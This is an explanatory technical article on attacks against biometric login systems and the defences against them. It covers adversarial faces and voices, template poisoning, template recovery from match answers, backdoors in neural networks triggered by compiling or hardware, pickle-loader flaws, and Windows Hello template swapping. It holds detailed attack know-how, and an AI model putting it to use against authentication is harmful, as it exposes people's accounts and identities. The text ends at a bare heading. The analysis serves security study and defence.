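The acceptance region is the set of inputs the matcher accepts. The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that a random stranger's sample falls in this region, so it depends on both the region and the distribution of real faces or voices. An attacker who can submit arbitrary data is not limited to real faces or voices, so the FMR puts no upper limit on that attacker's chance of success.

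*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) gives the example of a system that measures a single number between 0 and 1. The owner's samples all lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier that splits the range at 0.5 separates the owner from everyone else without error, but it also accepts half of all random numbers in the range. Training does not penalize a classifier for how it labels regions that contain no samples, so the classifier may assign large empty regions to the owner.

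To test this on faces, the team used a public network, FaceNet, to turn pictures of 100 people into embeddings of 512 numbers. For each person they trained a classifier to separate that person's embeddings from the others'. They then submitted a million random embeddings and 100,000 images of random coloured pixels. One system, a linear support vector machine with an equal error rate of 5%, accepted 12% of the random images.

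| Classifier | Equal error rate | Random embeddings accepted | Random images accepted | Random images accepted after retraining | Equal error rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% | 12% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Radial support vector machine | 4% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 4% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 7% |

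The random images all produced embeddings in a tiny part of the available space, so for any one user, the matcher probably accepted most of them or rejected most of them. The 12% may therefore be closer to the share of users who are vulnerable than to an attacker's independent chance of success on each attempt.

The retraining in the table added noise and embeddings of random images as examples of "not the owner". It worked well, but only because the team knew which inputs to expect. When they added artificial noise near the owner's embeddings but no random images, the linear classifier accepted 14% of random images, slightly more than before.

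Unlike these classifiers, a matcher that compares two embeddings by their cosine accepted almost no random embeddings in Zhao and colleagues' test on synthetic data, though it made more errors on ordinary samples. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2025) measured a threshold of 0.364 at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 for ArcFace, a widely used open face network. At that threshold, the matcher accepts every embedding within 69 degrees of the template. A random direction falls that close only about once in 10¹⁷ tries, because in 512 dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. Real strangers are accepted far more often because face embeddings cluster in a small part of the space. Against this kind of matcher, an attacker has to search for an accepted input instead of guessing at random.

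### Small changes that raise the score

An adversarial input is a sample that an attacker has altered slightly to change a model's answer. Starting from their own picture or voice recording *x*, the attacker looks for a small change δ that solves

maximize s(f(x + δ), t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number *i* in the input

The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. The attacker rarely has the template *t*, but can use the embedding of a photo of the owner instead.

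Small changes can be enough because an image contains so many numbers. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the score rises with the *i*th number. Moving every number by ε in its helpful direction raises the score by roughly

ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … )

A colour image of 160 by 160 pixels has 76,800 numbers, so each needs to add only about five millionths on average to raise the matcher's score by 0.4. This estimate holds only for small changes to the image, so common methods take many small steps. After each step, they recalculate how quickly the score changes with each number and trim the total change to the image back to the limit.

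Calculating these rates requires a copy of the network, known as white-box access. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, note that attackers usually lack it because designers seldom publish their networks' parameters. In a black-box attack, attackers can prepare the input on a different network, and it may also fool the real one. The survey also distinguishes impersonation from obfuscation, in which people avoid being recognized as themselves. Breaking into someone's account requires impersonation, which is harder because the input has to match one particular person.

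Many attackers have little reason to craft adversarial inputs. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Amazon's AI laboratory, rates them as an unlikely threat to remote face checks and deepfakes as a likely one. Anyone who can inject altered frames into a camera's feed can usually inject a video of the owner instead. Adversarial changes become more useful when the sample also has to fool a liveness check, or when a person is watching and the attacker cannot wear a mask of somebody else.

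### Worn, lit, filmed or played aloud

An attacker who cannot inject data has to put the change into the physical world. Printing, lighting, camera angle and compression all distort it, so a change calculated for one exact set of pixels often stops working. If *c* stands for one possible set of conditions, the attacker now has to solve

maximize the average over *c* of s(f(c(x + δ)), t)

The change must work across many conditions at once, which usually makes it larger and easier to see.

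*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists several ways researchers have done this for faces: patterned glasses, stickers, make-up, 3D-printed masks and projected light patterns. One of the printed masks could also evade anti-spoofing checks. According to the paper, such attacks often need special equipment or a new calculation for each person.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured how often altered voice recordings still fool speaker-verification models after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. They attacked eight models, using three playback and three recording devices. They also trained a neural network to imitate the distortion from loudspeaker, room and microphone, and accounted for that distortion when calculating how to alter the recordings. This raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points on average,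 and at least 33.5% of the attacks still worked after playback.

A much simpler optical method appeared in October 2026. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, placed a sheet of glass at 45 degrees in front of a phone camera, so that the target's face on a tablet appeared as a reflection over the attacker's face. The method needs no access to the model and no calculated pattern. The camera receives

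(1 − R) × attacker's face + R × target's face

where *R*, the share of light that the glass reflects, was about 9%. The target's face therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the attacker's to supply half the light.

The paper's highest acceptance rate is 32.75%, for ArcFace at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%. Most of those matches were to a third person who appeared in neither picture. ArcFace accepted only 6.73% of the frames as the intended target, little more than the 5% rate at which it accepts strangers without any trick. The best evidence for impersonation comes from a newer open model, buffalo_l, which accepted 7.26% of frames as the target at an FMR of 1%. The paper reports no tests at the far stricter thresholds that phones use.

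The three PAD models in the experiment classified about 80% to 96% of the strongest attack frames as live. But the experiment used photographs on a laptop screen in place of live attackers, and the models accepted 90% to 95% of those photographs even without the reflection. A working check should have rejected them. The result therefore provides little evidence of how a competent liveness check would respond to the reflection. The experiment also did not include a depth camera.

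### Passing the liveness check too

If PAD model *g* has its own threshold κ, a physical adversarial sample has to meet two conditions at once:

s(f(c(x + δ)), t) ≥ τ and g(c(x + δ)) ≥ κ

A change that helps with one can hurt the other. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this on voices in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*. They cloned each target's voice and altered only the quiet parts of the recording, where people are unlikely to hear a difference. They estimate that ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. Without knowing the models' internals, their program submitted a version, observed the result and adjusted the next one, making up to 100 attempts with each of three kinds of alteration.

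| Matcher | With the RawNet2 spoof detector | With RawGAT-ST | With RawPC-Darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Vectors | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| DeepSpeaker | 59% | 71% | 30% |

These success rates come from a standard collection of synthetic speech. The attack succeeded more often on a second collection, but DeepSpeaker with RawPC-Darts again resisted it best. Kamel and colleagues explain that changes strong enough to fool RawPC-Darts also damaged the features the matcher uses to recognize the speaker.

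The attack also succeeded in 98% of cases against Azure's speaker verification, a commercial matcher, with no separate spoof detector in place. That figure covers the cloned voice and the alterations together, so it does not show how much the alterations contributed. The team only simulated playback through the air. The search could take up to 300 attempts, so a service that blocked an account after five failures would cut off most of it.

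### Enrolling the attacker along with the owner

Poisoning the training data changes what the system accepts, so the attacker can later log in with their own unaltered face. The easiest time to do this is enrolment. In *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, Cole, Newman and Lin (2021) simulated a website that asks new users for ten photos, then replaced some of each user's photos with another person's before training the recognition system. When five of the ten photos were the attacker's, the system recognized the attacker as the account's owner more than 90% of the time, and the real owner could still log in. Choosing an attacker who looked like the victim made little difference.

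The researchers also opened one account with BioID and enrolled a woman and then a man in it. Both could log in afterwards. This confirms the weakness on a real service, but the test used only one pair of people and did not involve intercepting any data. An outside attacker would first have to break into the connection between the victim and the website, for example through a vulnerable home router, and get past its encryption.

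Some systems offer a later opportunity, because they update the template as the owner's appearance changes. Suppose a system stores the average of *n* embeddings and adds each newly accepted embedding *z*:

new average = old average + (z − old average) / (n + 1)

An attacker who repeatedly submits samples just inside the acceptance region can pull the template's average embedding towards their own face. If the region has radius *r* and the template starts with ten embeddings, ten samples at the region's edge, each in the direction of the attacker's face, move its centre by about 0.67*r*. An attacker whose face was well outside the region at first may then be inside it.

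Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, tested such an attack on modern face networks. They assumed an attacker with physical access to the sensor and one photo of the owner, but no access to the stored template. The attacker presents a series of altered versions of their own face, each a little less like the owner. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten samples when the attacker had a copy of the network, and in about 15% when the attacker had to rely on a substitute network.

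The study did not attack a finished product. Face ID also updates its template, but an attacker would have to defeat its depth and liveness checks with every sample, and Apple keeps the additional embeddings only for a limited number of matches. Windows Hello asked for the PIN or password before an update, so an attacker with only a suitable face could not poison its template this way.

More recent work on poisoning focuses on the model's training data. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when it receives a certain trigger. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one such attack, which used voice conversion and succeeded 99.94% of the time after altering 1% of the training data. Login systems are harder to attack this way because the victim is usually absent from the training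 data. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) gets around this by looking for a training speaker whose voice resembles the victim's and using that speaker's trigger. These attacks require influence over the training data, which a supplier may have but a phone thief does not. Other backdoors rely on memory faults or on the processor that runs the model.

### Recovering a template from yes and no

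Even if a service encrypts every stored template and never reveals a score, an attacker can learn a template by submitting carefully chosen embeddings and seeing whether each one matches. Rahimi and colleagues published the first such attack in 2025.

Some matchers measure the distance between two embeddings instead of the angle. Their acceptance region is a sphere centred on the template *t*, so finding the centre reveals the template. Three points on a circle determine its centre. For a sphere in *d* dimensions, it takes *d* + 1 points on the surface, or 513 for an embedding of 512 numbers.

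The attacker first submits embeddings of strangers until the service accepts one, which takes 1/FMR attempts on average. The attacker then picks a second point in a random direction from the accepted one, far enough away to lie outside the sphere. The line between the two points must cross the sphere's surface. Testing the midpoint shows which half of the line contains the crossing, and each further test halves the segment that contains it. After 20 tests, the attacker has located the crossing to within about one millionth of the original distance.

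Repeating this in 513 random directions gives points q₁ to q₅₁₃, all at the same unknown distance *r* from the template:

‖qᵢ − t‖² = r²

Subtracting the equation for each point from the equation for the last one removes both *r* and the squared length of *t*, leaving 512 simple linear equations:

2 (q₅₁₃ − qᵢ) · t = ‖q₅₁₃‖² − ‖qᵢ‖²

A computer solves these almost instantly. The expected number of attempts is

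20 × (512 + 1) + 1/FMR

| FMR | Finding one accepted embedding | Locating 513 points on the surface | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,260 | 10,360 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,260 | 11,260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,260 | 20,260 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,260 | 60,260 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,260 | 1,010,260 |

Rahimi and colleagues tested the attack at the first two error rates on 300 people, using ArcFace and FaceNet, and recovered the templates almost exactly. An attacker can use a recovered template to rebuild a face. A stricter threshold lengthens the attack only by delaying the first accepted embedding. A photo of the owner may provide that embedding on the first try, and the attacker then needs about 10,260 more attempts at any FMR.

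Their later paper, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), extends the method to cosine matchers, whose acceptance region is a cone around the template. Each point on the cone's surface gives a linear equation directly, so 512 points are enough to recover the template. Across two face collections, two networks and both kinds of matcher, the attack recovered 97.6% to 100% of templates with an error below 1% of the threshold.

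The 2026 paper also reduces the number of attempts from more than 10,000 to about 2,000. An image generator trained on faces helps fill in the missing information, since only a small fraction of possible embeddings belong to plausible faces. The reduction applies to the points on the surface, not to the search for the first accepted embedding, so it matters less at a very low FMR.

Encryption does not prevent any of this. With homomorphic encryption, a server can compare two encrypted embeddings without decrypting them. But the system must still accept the right people and reject the others, and the attack uses only those answers. The same applies to any other protection that preserves the matcher's accuracy. The 2025 experiments calculated the answers directly instead of running the full encrypted comparison. Encryption would slow each attempt without changing the number of attempts needed.

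The attack has two demanding preconditions. The attacker must be able to submit chosen embeddings, for instance by controlling the device that computes them, and must have access to the same face network. Neither paper reports an attack on a commercial login. Face ID, for example, accepts signed data from its own camera and computes the embeddings inside the Secure Enclave.

### What the defences cost

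Template recovery needs 20,260 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and a phone's hardware-enforced limit on attempts stops it long before that. An open web service may have no such limit, and at one attempt a second the attack would take less than six hours. A limit of ten attempts a day would stretch it to five and a half years.

The limit has to count successful attempts as well as failures. Many of the midpoint tests succeed, and if each success resets the counter, a rule that blocks an account after five consecutive failures may do little to stop an attacker who has an accepted embedding. Online limits may also let anyone who knows a username lock its owner out by failing on purpose.

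Rahimi and colleagues suggest detecting sequences of attempts that search for the boundary, or varying the threshold at random, but they tested neither defence. A varying threshold would make some genuine logins unpredictable. It would probably slow the attack more than stop it, because an attacker could repeat each attempt and take the majority result. Hiding the score has fewer drawbacks and is worth doing, because the method in the 2026 paper needs only about 50 well-chosen attempts when a service reveals scores.

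Changing the model is a weaker remedy. In adversarial training, developers add altered samples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Kilany and Mahfouz report that this takes longer than ordinary training and leaves models vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Developers can also filter out suspicious changes before matching, but filtering every sample can cause more false rejections.

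Wang and colleagues' voice detector has an equal error rate of 11.2%, meaning it can be set to miss about one attack in nine while flagging about one genuine recording in nine. If a system already refuses its owner 10% of the time, adding the detector at this setting would raise refusals to about 20%, assuming its false flags are independent of the existing refusals.

More false alarms are acceptable in a detector for poisoned updates, because each one only prevents the template from adapting to one sample. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that looks for a series of updates pulling the template in the same direction. Its equal error rate was between 7% and 14%, and it caught over 99% of attacks within two samples. Requiring a PIN before each update is simpler but less convenient.

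False alarms are a bigger problem at enrolment. Cole and colleagues' detector was more than 90% accurate. But if one enrolment in 10,000 is poisoned and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, staff would have to check about a thousand honest customers for every attack. A website can reduce that work by enrolling people over a separately authenticated connection, so that an attacker cannot add photos.

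## The software that loads, converts and runs the model

A trained matcher starts out as a file of millions of numbers, called weights, on a developer's computer. A face login on a phone, a server or a door terminal depends on other programs to read that file, translate it for the target processor, often round the weights to save memory, and run the result.

| Step | What the login trusts | What a fault can give an attacker |
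|---|---|---|
| Model file | The weights are the ones the developer tested | A matcher or PAD model with a backdoor |
| Loader | The file contains only data | Code of their own, running with the loading program's rights |
| Converter or compiler | The translated model gives the same answers | A backdoor that was inactive during testing |
| Reduced-precision version | Rounding the weights does no harm | The same, with more room to hide it |
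| Runtime library | It calculates correctly and handles memory safely | Control of the program that computes the match score |
| Accelerator driver | It keeps different programs' data apart | Often control of the kernel |

The runtime library carries out the model's operations, and the driver passes them to the accelerator. Moving the matcher into an isolated execution environment protects it from a faulty driver in the ordinary kernel. But the runtime library has to move with it, and a flaw in that library then gives an attacker a way into the isolated environment.

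### Model files that run code

PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call functions, so loading a file from an untrusted source can run malicious code. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting is supposed to restrict the loader to the kinds of data a model needs.

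Ji'an Zhou found a way around this setting. According to the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe, but a malicious file could still run commands on the computer that loaded it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

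Nine months later, another flaw in the same restricted loader became public. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reports that the loader did not properly check a file's instructions or its description of the stored data, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fixed version.

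Both flaws are in a general toolkit, and none of these records describes an attack on a login. Exploiting either flaw requires someone to load the malicious file. Phones usually run a converted copy of the model with different software, so the more likely targets are a developer's computer and a server that checks faces for many customers. On such a server, the attacker's code could lower the threshold without changing the model, or copy templates as they pass through.

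### Copying a model out of an app

An Android app comes as an archive that the phone's owner can unpack, so the owner can copy any model inside it. Encryption makes this harder, but the app has to decrypt the model before running it, and someone who controls the phone can read the app's memory. The code around the model can also help an attacker. IOActive found the OnePlus 7 Pro's spoofing threshold by examining its face application.

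A copied model doesn't unlock anything by itself, because it doesn't contain the owner's template or the key. But it gives the attacker white-box access, and Lovisotto and colleagues' poisoning attack was far more successful with that access than with a substitute network. An attacker can also practise against a copied PAD model an unlimited number of times.

If the model stays on a server, attackers can try to imitate it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker sends a service many queries, trains a substitute model on the answers, and uses the results to choose better queries. A phone login is a poor target because it returns only yes or no and stops accepting attempts after a few failures. A web service that returns exact similarity scores reveals much more. Attackers with physical access to a chip can sometimes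 also recover the model's weights from the chip's power use.

### Why two processors disagree

Copying leaves the model unchanged, but compiling it for another processor can change its answers slightly. The cause is rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart, so the order of a calculation matters:

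(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first calculation, the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and the software chooses an order that suits the processor. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) give the example of squaring 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, and adding the results. The total should be exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 processor gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905.

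Compilers cause similar differences by merging steps. One might turn ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 into 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equivalent but involves different rounding.

Such a small difference in score hardly ever matters for a matcher that nobody has tampered with, because the answer changes only if the threshold lies between the two scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the owner's scores are centred on 0.7 and the threshold is 0.41, a difference of one millionth would change the result of about one genuine login in 5.6 million. To exploit such differences, an attacker has to prepare a model in which a tiny change has a large effect.

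### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Chen, Peng and colleagues prepared such models in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025). In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model for download. The victim tests it, finds nothing wrong, and compiles it with an unmodified compiler. The attacker normally needs to know which compiler the victim will use.

The attack relies on an activation function, a simple operation between a network's layers. A common one returns

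max(0, u − v)

where *u* is a value calculated by the earlier layers and *v* is a constant stored in the model. The researchers designed a small patch, the trigger, that raises *u* beyond the values that normal pictures produce. They then chose *v* so that, for most pictures with the patch,

u before compilation < v < u after compilation

The function therefore returns zero before compilation and a small positive number afterwards. The researchers trained the remaining layers to output the attacker's category when they receive that number. Normal pictures produce values below *v* in both versions.

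They tested six image classifiers with three compilers, each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's category no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models similarly to clean ones. After compilation, the patch worked on 96.6% to 100% of pictures, though the paper's abstract gives only the 100% figure. On pictures without the patch, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same answer more than 99.9% of the time.

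The team also tuned one backdoor to a single compiler on the graphics card. It succeeded 99.79% of the time with that combination and stayed at chance level, about 10.8%, with the other five combinations of compiler and processor. A laboratory that tested the model only with those five would have missed the backdoor, even if it had the trigger.

Chen and colleagues then looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public model library. In 31 of them, they found pixel patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation at least 80% of the time. The patterns were large, and the researchers built them from pictures they had adjusted until the model's two leading categories almost tied. Compilation can therefore change decisions even when nobody intends it to. This is less worrying for a login system, because an attacker who can bring a face's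 score within a millionth of the threshold can probably push it over without relying on compilation.

None of these experiments used an authentication model. A PAD model looks like the easier target, since it sorts samples into live and fake much as the tested classifiers sort pictures into categories. A trigger could make it accept a fake print as live, but the print would still have to match the owner's. An embedding network has no fixed categories, so the attacker would have to tie the trigger to a particular victim's face while preparing the model. The trigger would also have to work after being photographed, whereas the researchers added theirs digitally.

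Reducing a model's precision changes it far more than reordering a sum does. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 255 evenly spaced 8-bit values, each weight can move by up to 0.004. Rounding to 32-bit precision moves a number just below 1 by at most about 0.00000003. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier papers on models that become backdoored only after rounding to lower precision.

### Hardware-Triggered Backdoors

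Möller and colleagues altered a model so that switching it between two processors, with nothing else changed, made it put one chosen picture in a different category. The model behaved almost normally on everything else.

They started by adjusting the weights until the two highest category scores for that picture nearly tied. It is hard to calculate which category will then score highest after rounding, so they generated hundreds of variants of the model and kept one whose top category differed between the processors. Some variants had their weights in a different order, which changes the rounding but not the mathematical result. Others had a few altered bits. For a Vision Transformer, one of the three networks in the study, the near-tie alone made the top category differ in 56% of attempts. Using both kinds of variant raised this to 96%.

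The experiments covered five Nvidia setups, including an A100 divided into virtual processors. For each pair of setups, the researchers made 100 attempts, each with a different picture. They also tried the harder task of changing the answer on one setup while keeping it correct on all the others. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average over pairs, using 32-bit numbers, and the second is for the harder task.

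| Processor | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% / 64% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 94% |
| A100 | 98% / 90% | 75% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
| A100, divided | 98% / 93% | 75% / not tested | 100% / 94% |
| A40 | 94% / 69% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% / 66% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 99% |

Both 75% figures arise because the ordinary and divided A100 gave identical results with ResNet-18, so the attack always failed for that pair and always succeeded for the other three. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An attacker can also prepare several pictures for one model, but the attack succeeded less often as the number grew and was ineffective with five.

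The paper's experiments covered only classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday pictures. They did not include face, voice or fingerprint matchers, or any phone processor.

Its measurements also suggest that an attacker targeting a login would probably have to inject the exact prepared image behind the sensor. The backdoors survived random changes of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step a 32-bit number can take, or roughly 0.00006 for a value just below 1, but larger changes soon disabled them. A single brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two captures of the same face differ by more than that.

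The most plausible target is therefore a server that checks uploaded selfies, run by a company that tests its models on one kind of processor and deploys them on another. A supplier able to alter the model could plant an ordinary backdoor instead, but with a hardware-triggered one, investigators who rerun the suspicious image on a test machine see the correct answer.

### The ZKTeco door terminal

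Attackers may not need to attack the model itself if the software around it is weak enough. In June 2024, the security company Kaspersky published a study of a ZKTeco door terminal that accepts a face, a password, an electronic pass or a QR code. Kaspersky (2024) reports that organizations use such readers in places such as offices, hospitals, and nuclear and chemical plants.

*QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist site, explains that the terminal inserted the text of a QR code directly into a database query. A code containing part of a database command could therefore change the query, a flaw known as SQL injection. The terminal then treated whoever held the code as the last legitimate user it had admitted. NIST's *CVE-2023-3938 Detail* lists the ZKTeco ProFace X and two Smartec terminals among the affected devices.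 The attack did not involve the face matcher, so a more accurate matcher would not have prevented it.

The researchers found 24 flaws, including seven memory overflows and five ways to make the terminal run commands. Every service ran with the highest privileges, so one flaw that allowed code execution was enough to take over the device. The network interface had no password by default, and an administrator who set one could choose only a number up to 999,999.

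Some flaws let an attacker add their own photo to the user database, so the matcher would accept them even though it was working as designed. Others exposed users' photos. An attacker could pass as a user by showing the camera a printed copy, but only if the terminal's warmth detection was off.

When Kaspersky published its findings, it did not know whether patches existed. Three days later, ZKTeco's *System Update Notification* (2024) announced firmware for "minor vulnerabilities" in some of its terminals. The notice did not mention Kaspersky or identify the flaws, so it is unclear whether the update fixed all 24. Some terminals probably never received it, because customers had to download the firmware themselves and install it from a USB drive.

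Criminals have since exploited a different ZKTeco flaw, in the company's BioTime management software. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-38950*, it allowed anyone to read files on the system without logging in. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack in May 2025. In April 2026, ZKTeco (2026) warned customers about another flaw, in camera software, that could let attackers bypass authentication and gain administrative control. The papers on compiler and hardware backdoors report only laboratory experiments, so ordinary software flaws are the more pressing problem for a buyer of door terminals.

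### Signatures, file formats and tests

A developer can sign a model file cryptographically, and the device can check the signature before loading the model. This detects changes made after signing, but a backdoored model that the developer unknowingly signed will still pass the check. Compiling the model produces a new file, so the developer has to sign the final version as well as the original.

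The device must also enforce the check, for updates as well as models. CISA's *ICSA-26-106-03* (2026) warns of flaws in several products from Anviz, another maker of access-control devices, that could give an attacker full control. Two of these products, the CX7 and CX2 Lite, unpack update packages and run a script from them without verifying where the packages came from, according to Lutra Security's *Anviz Products Download of Code Without Integrity Check* (2026). Anviz did not respond when CISA tried to coordinate a fix. Encrypting updates does not replace signing them. ZKTeco encrypted its updates, but Securelist reports that the key consisted of the last 16 bytes of the update file and the file's size, so anyone with the file could work out the key.

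Safer file formats, such as safetensors, store the names, sizes and values of the weights but no executable code, which removes the main danger of pickle files. The weights can still contain a backdoor, because malicious weights are also valid numbers, and the program that reads the file can still have memory errors.

Testing the compiled, rounded model on the same kind of processor as the finished product can reveal accidental changes. It would probably not reveal Chen and colleagues' backdoor, because the compiled models behaved normally on every kind of picture a tester would be likely to try. Backdoor detectors are also harder to use on compiled models. Some need to calculate how the output responds to each part of the input, and compiled models usually lack the functions for that. Tools that verify compilers check mainly for logical errors, but these rounding differences are normal in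 floating-point arithmetic.

A company that uses someone else's model can instead train it a little further on clean data before compiling it. One training step reduced the success rate of Möller and colleagues' backdoors to 6% for the Vision Transformer, 0.3% for ResNet-18 and zero for EfficientNetV2-S. Switching part of the calculation to lower precision left success rates of 10% to 25%.

The compiler backdoors were more persistent. After further training, the trigger still worked on 24%, 18% and 5% of pictures in three models, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% by chance. Further training also changes a matcher's scores, so the company has to measure the error rates again.

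## Stored templates, the release of the key and isolated execution

Even when a matcher loads and runs correctly, the system can log in the wrong person, because the matcher's result depends on the template it receives and other software has to turn that result into permission to use a key. Windows Hello for Business, the company-network version of Microsoft's biometric login, is a well-documented example. The German security agency BSI paid the security firm ERNW to analyze it, and ERNW's researchers Baptiste David and Tillmann Oßwald began publishing their findings in June 2025.

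### From a face to a signed Kerberos request

In a company network, a central server called the identity provider accepts or rejects logins. With Windows Hello for Business, the user's computer authenticates to that server with a signature instead of a password. The identity provider holds the public key, and the computer's TPM, if it has one, protects the private key.

The user can unlock the private key with what Microsoft calls a gesture, such as a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. David and Oßwald (2025) explain in *Windows Hello for Business* that there are several encrypted copies of a single authentication key, one for each gesture and each protected by a different key. An attacker therefore needs to defeat only the weakest gesture that the user has set up.

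ERNW's blog describes the whole login in Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business*. Slightly simplified, a face login to Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks, runs as follows:

1. The login screen loads a component for face login, which asks the Windows Biometric Service who is in front of the computer.
2. The service fetches frames from the camera, runs presentation attack detection (PAD) and compares the face with the templates in its database.
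3. If a template matches, the service returns the account identifier stored with it and an authorization ticket.
4. The face component passes the ticket to Microsoft Passport, the part of Windows that manages these keys. Passport redeems the ticket with the biometric service, which allows the decryption of the "protector data", a secret that authorizes use of the key in the TPM.
5. Passport creates a temporary PIN that refers to the protector data without revealing them. The login screen sends this PIN and the account identifier to LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.
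6. LSASS prepares a request in Kerberos, the network's login protocol. Passport checks the temporary PIN and uses the protector data to authorize the key, and the TPM signs.
7. Active Directory checks the signature and logs the user in.

The camera is last used in the second step, and the TPM first signs something in the sixth. In the steps between, ordinary Windows software carries the result from the camera to the TPM.

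### Loose coupling and a missing secret

David and Oßwald identify two weaknesses in this design. One is that matching and key use are only loosely coupled. The matcher produces a single bit,

b = 1 if s(f(x), t) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

and Windows decrypts the protector data if b = 1. But the key for that decryption does not depend on the face *x*. The condition "if b = 1" is an instruction in a program, so someone who controls the program can skip it, and someone who controls the template *t* can make it true for a different face. A password works differently, because Windows uses a hash of the password in the login calculation itself. Without the password or its hash, there is nothing to calculate with.

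The other weakness is that no secret from outside the machine protects the template database. Windows encrypts each user's template and stores the key for the templates in the file's header, along with a checksum of the rest of the file. It encrypts the header too, but everything needed to decrypt it is on the same computer. The biometric service, which runs under the system's own account, must be able to open the database before anyone has logged in, so it cannot require a password first. An administrator can gather the same information and decrypt the database too.

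Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn found a similar problem with the protector data in 2024. According to Insinuator, an administrator could decrypt the data and log in as any enrolled user without presenting a face. Fixing only the template database would therefore leave another route to the same key.

The coupling is just as loose once the user has logged in. In *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence*, Mollema shows that a program with an ordinary user's rights can have the key sign data during an open session without asking for a PIN or a face, because Windows relies on cached data. The private key never leaves the TPM, but an attacker with malware in the session can use such a signature to log in to Microsoft's cloud service from another computer, register a new device there and obtain a renewable 90-day token. Mollema notes that Microsoft did not block this technique,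 since it is more or less a consequence of the design, and suggests that companies look for Windows Hello logins without a device identity.

### Face Swap and Faceplant

ERNW demonstrated the template problem in July 2025 with its Face Swap attack. A local administrator and a user of the company network had both enrolled their faces on one computer. According to Insinuator, the researchers swapped the account identifiers attached to the two templates and updated the checksum. When the administrator next looked into the camera, the matcher correctly recognized the face, but the identifier attached to its template now belonged to the other user. Windows therefore issued a genuine ticket for that account and the TPM made a valid signature for the wrong person, even though the camera, the model and the chip had all worked as intended.

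Faceplant, which followed in August, removed the need for two people to enrol on the target computer. According to Insinuator, an attacker enrols on any other machine, extracts the resulting template and puts it in the victim's record on the target. TechSpot reports that Oßwald told The Register the important difference was that an attacker could prepare the template anywhere.

Both attacks require administrator rights on a computer where the victim has enrolled a face, and Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) must be off. The attacker also has to present a matching face to that computer or feed in false camera data. Anyone who meets these substantial requirements already controls the computer, but the attack also gives them the victim's identity on the network. For example, a technician who administers a laptop on which the finance director has enrolled could open the director's files on a server,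 which administering the laptop should not allow.

Oßwald and David reported Face Swap to Microsoft. They did not expect a fix, because Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved and already offered ESS, which blocks the attack. According to BornCity, the researchers thought a fix would require extensive rewriting. They advised companies without ESS to turn off biometric login and have employees use a PIN.

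### When BSI prefers a PIN

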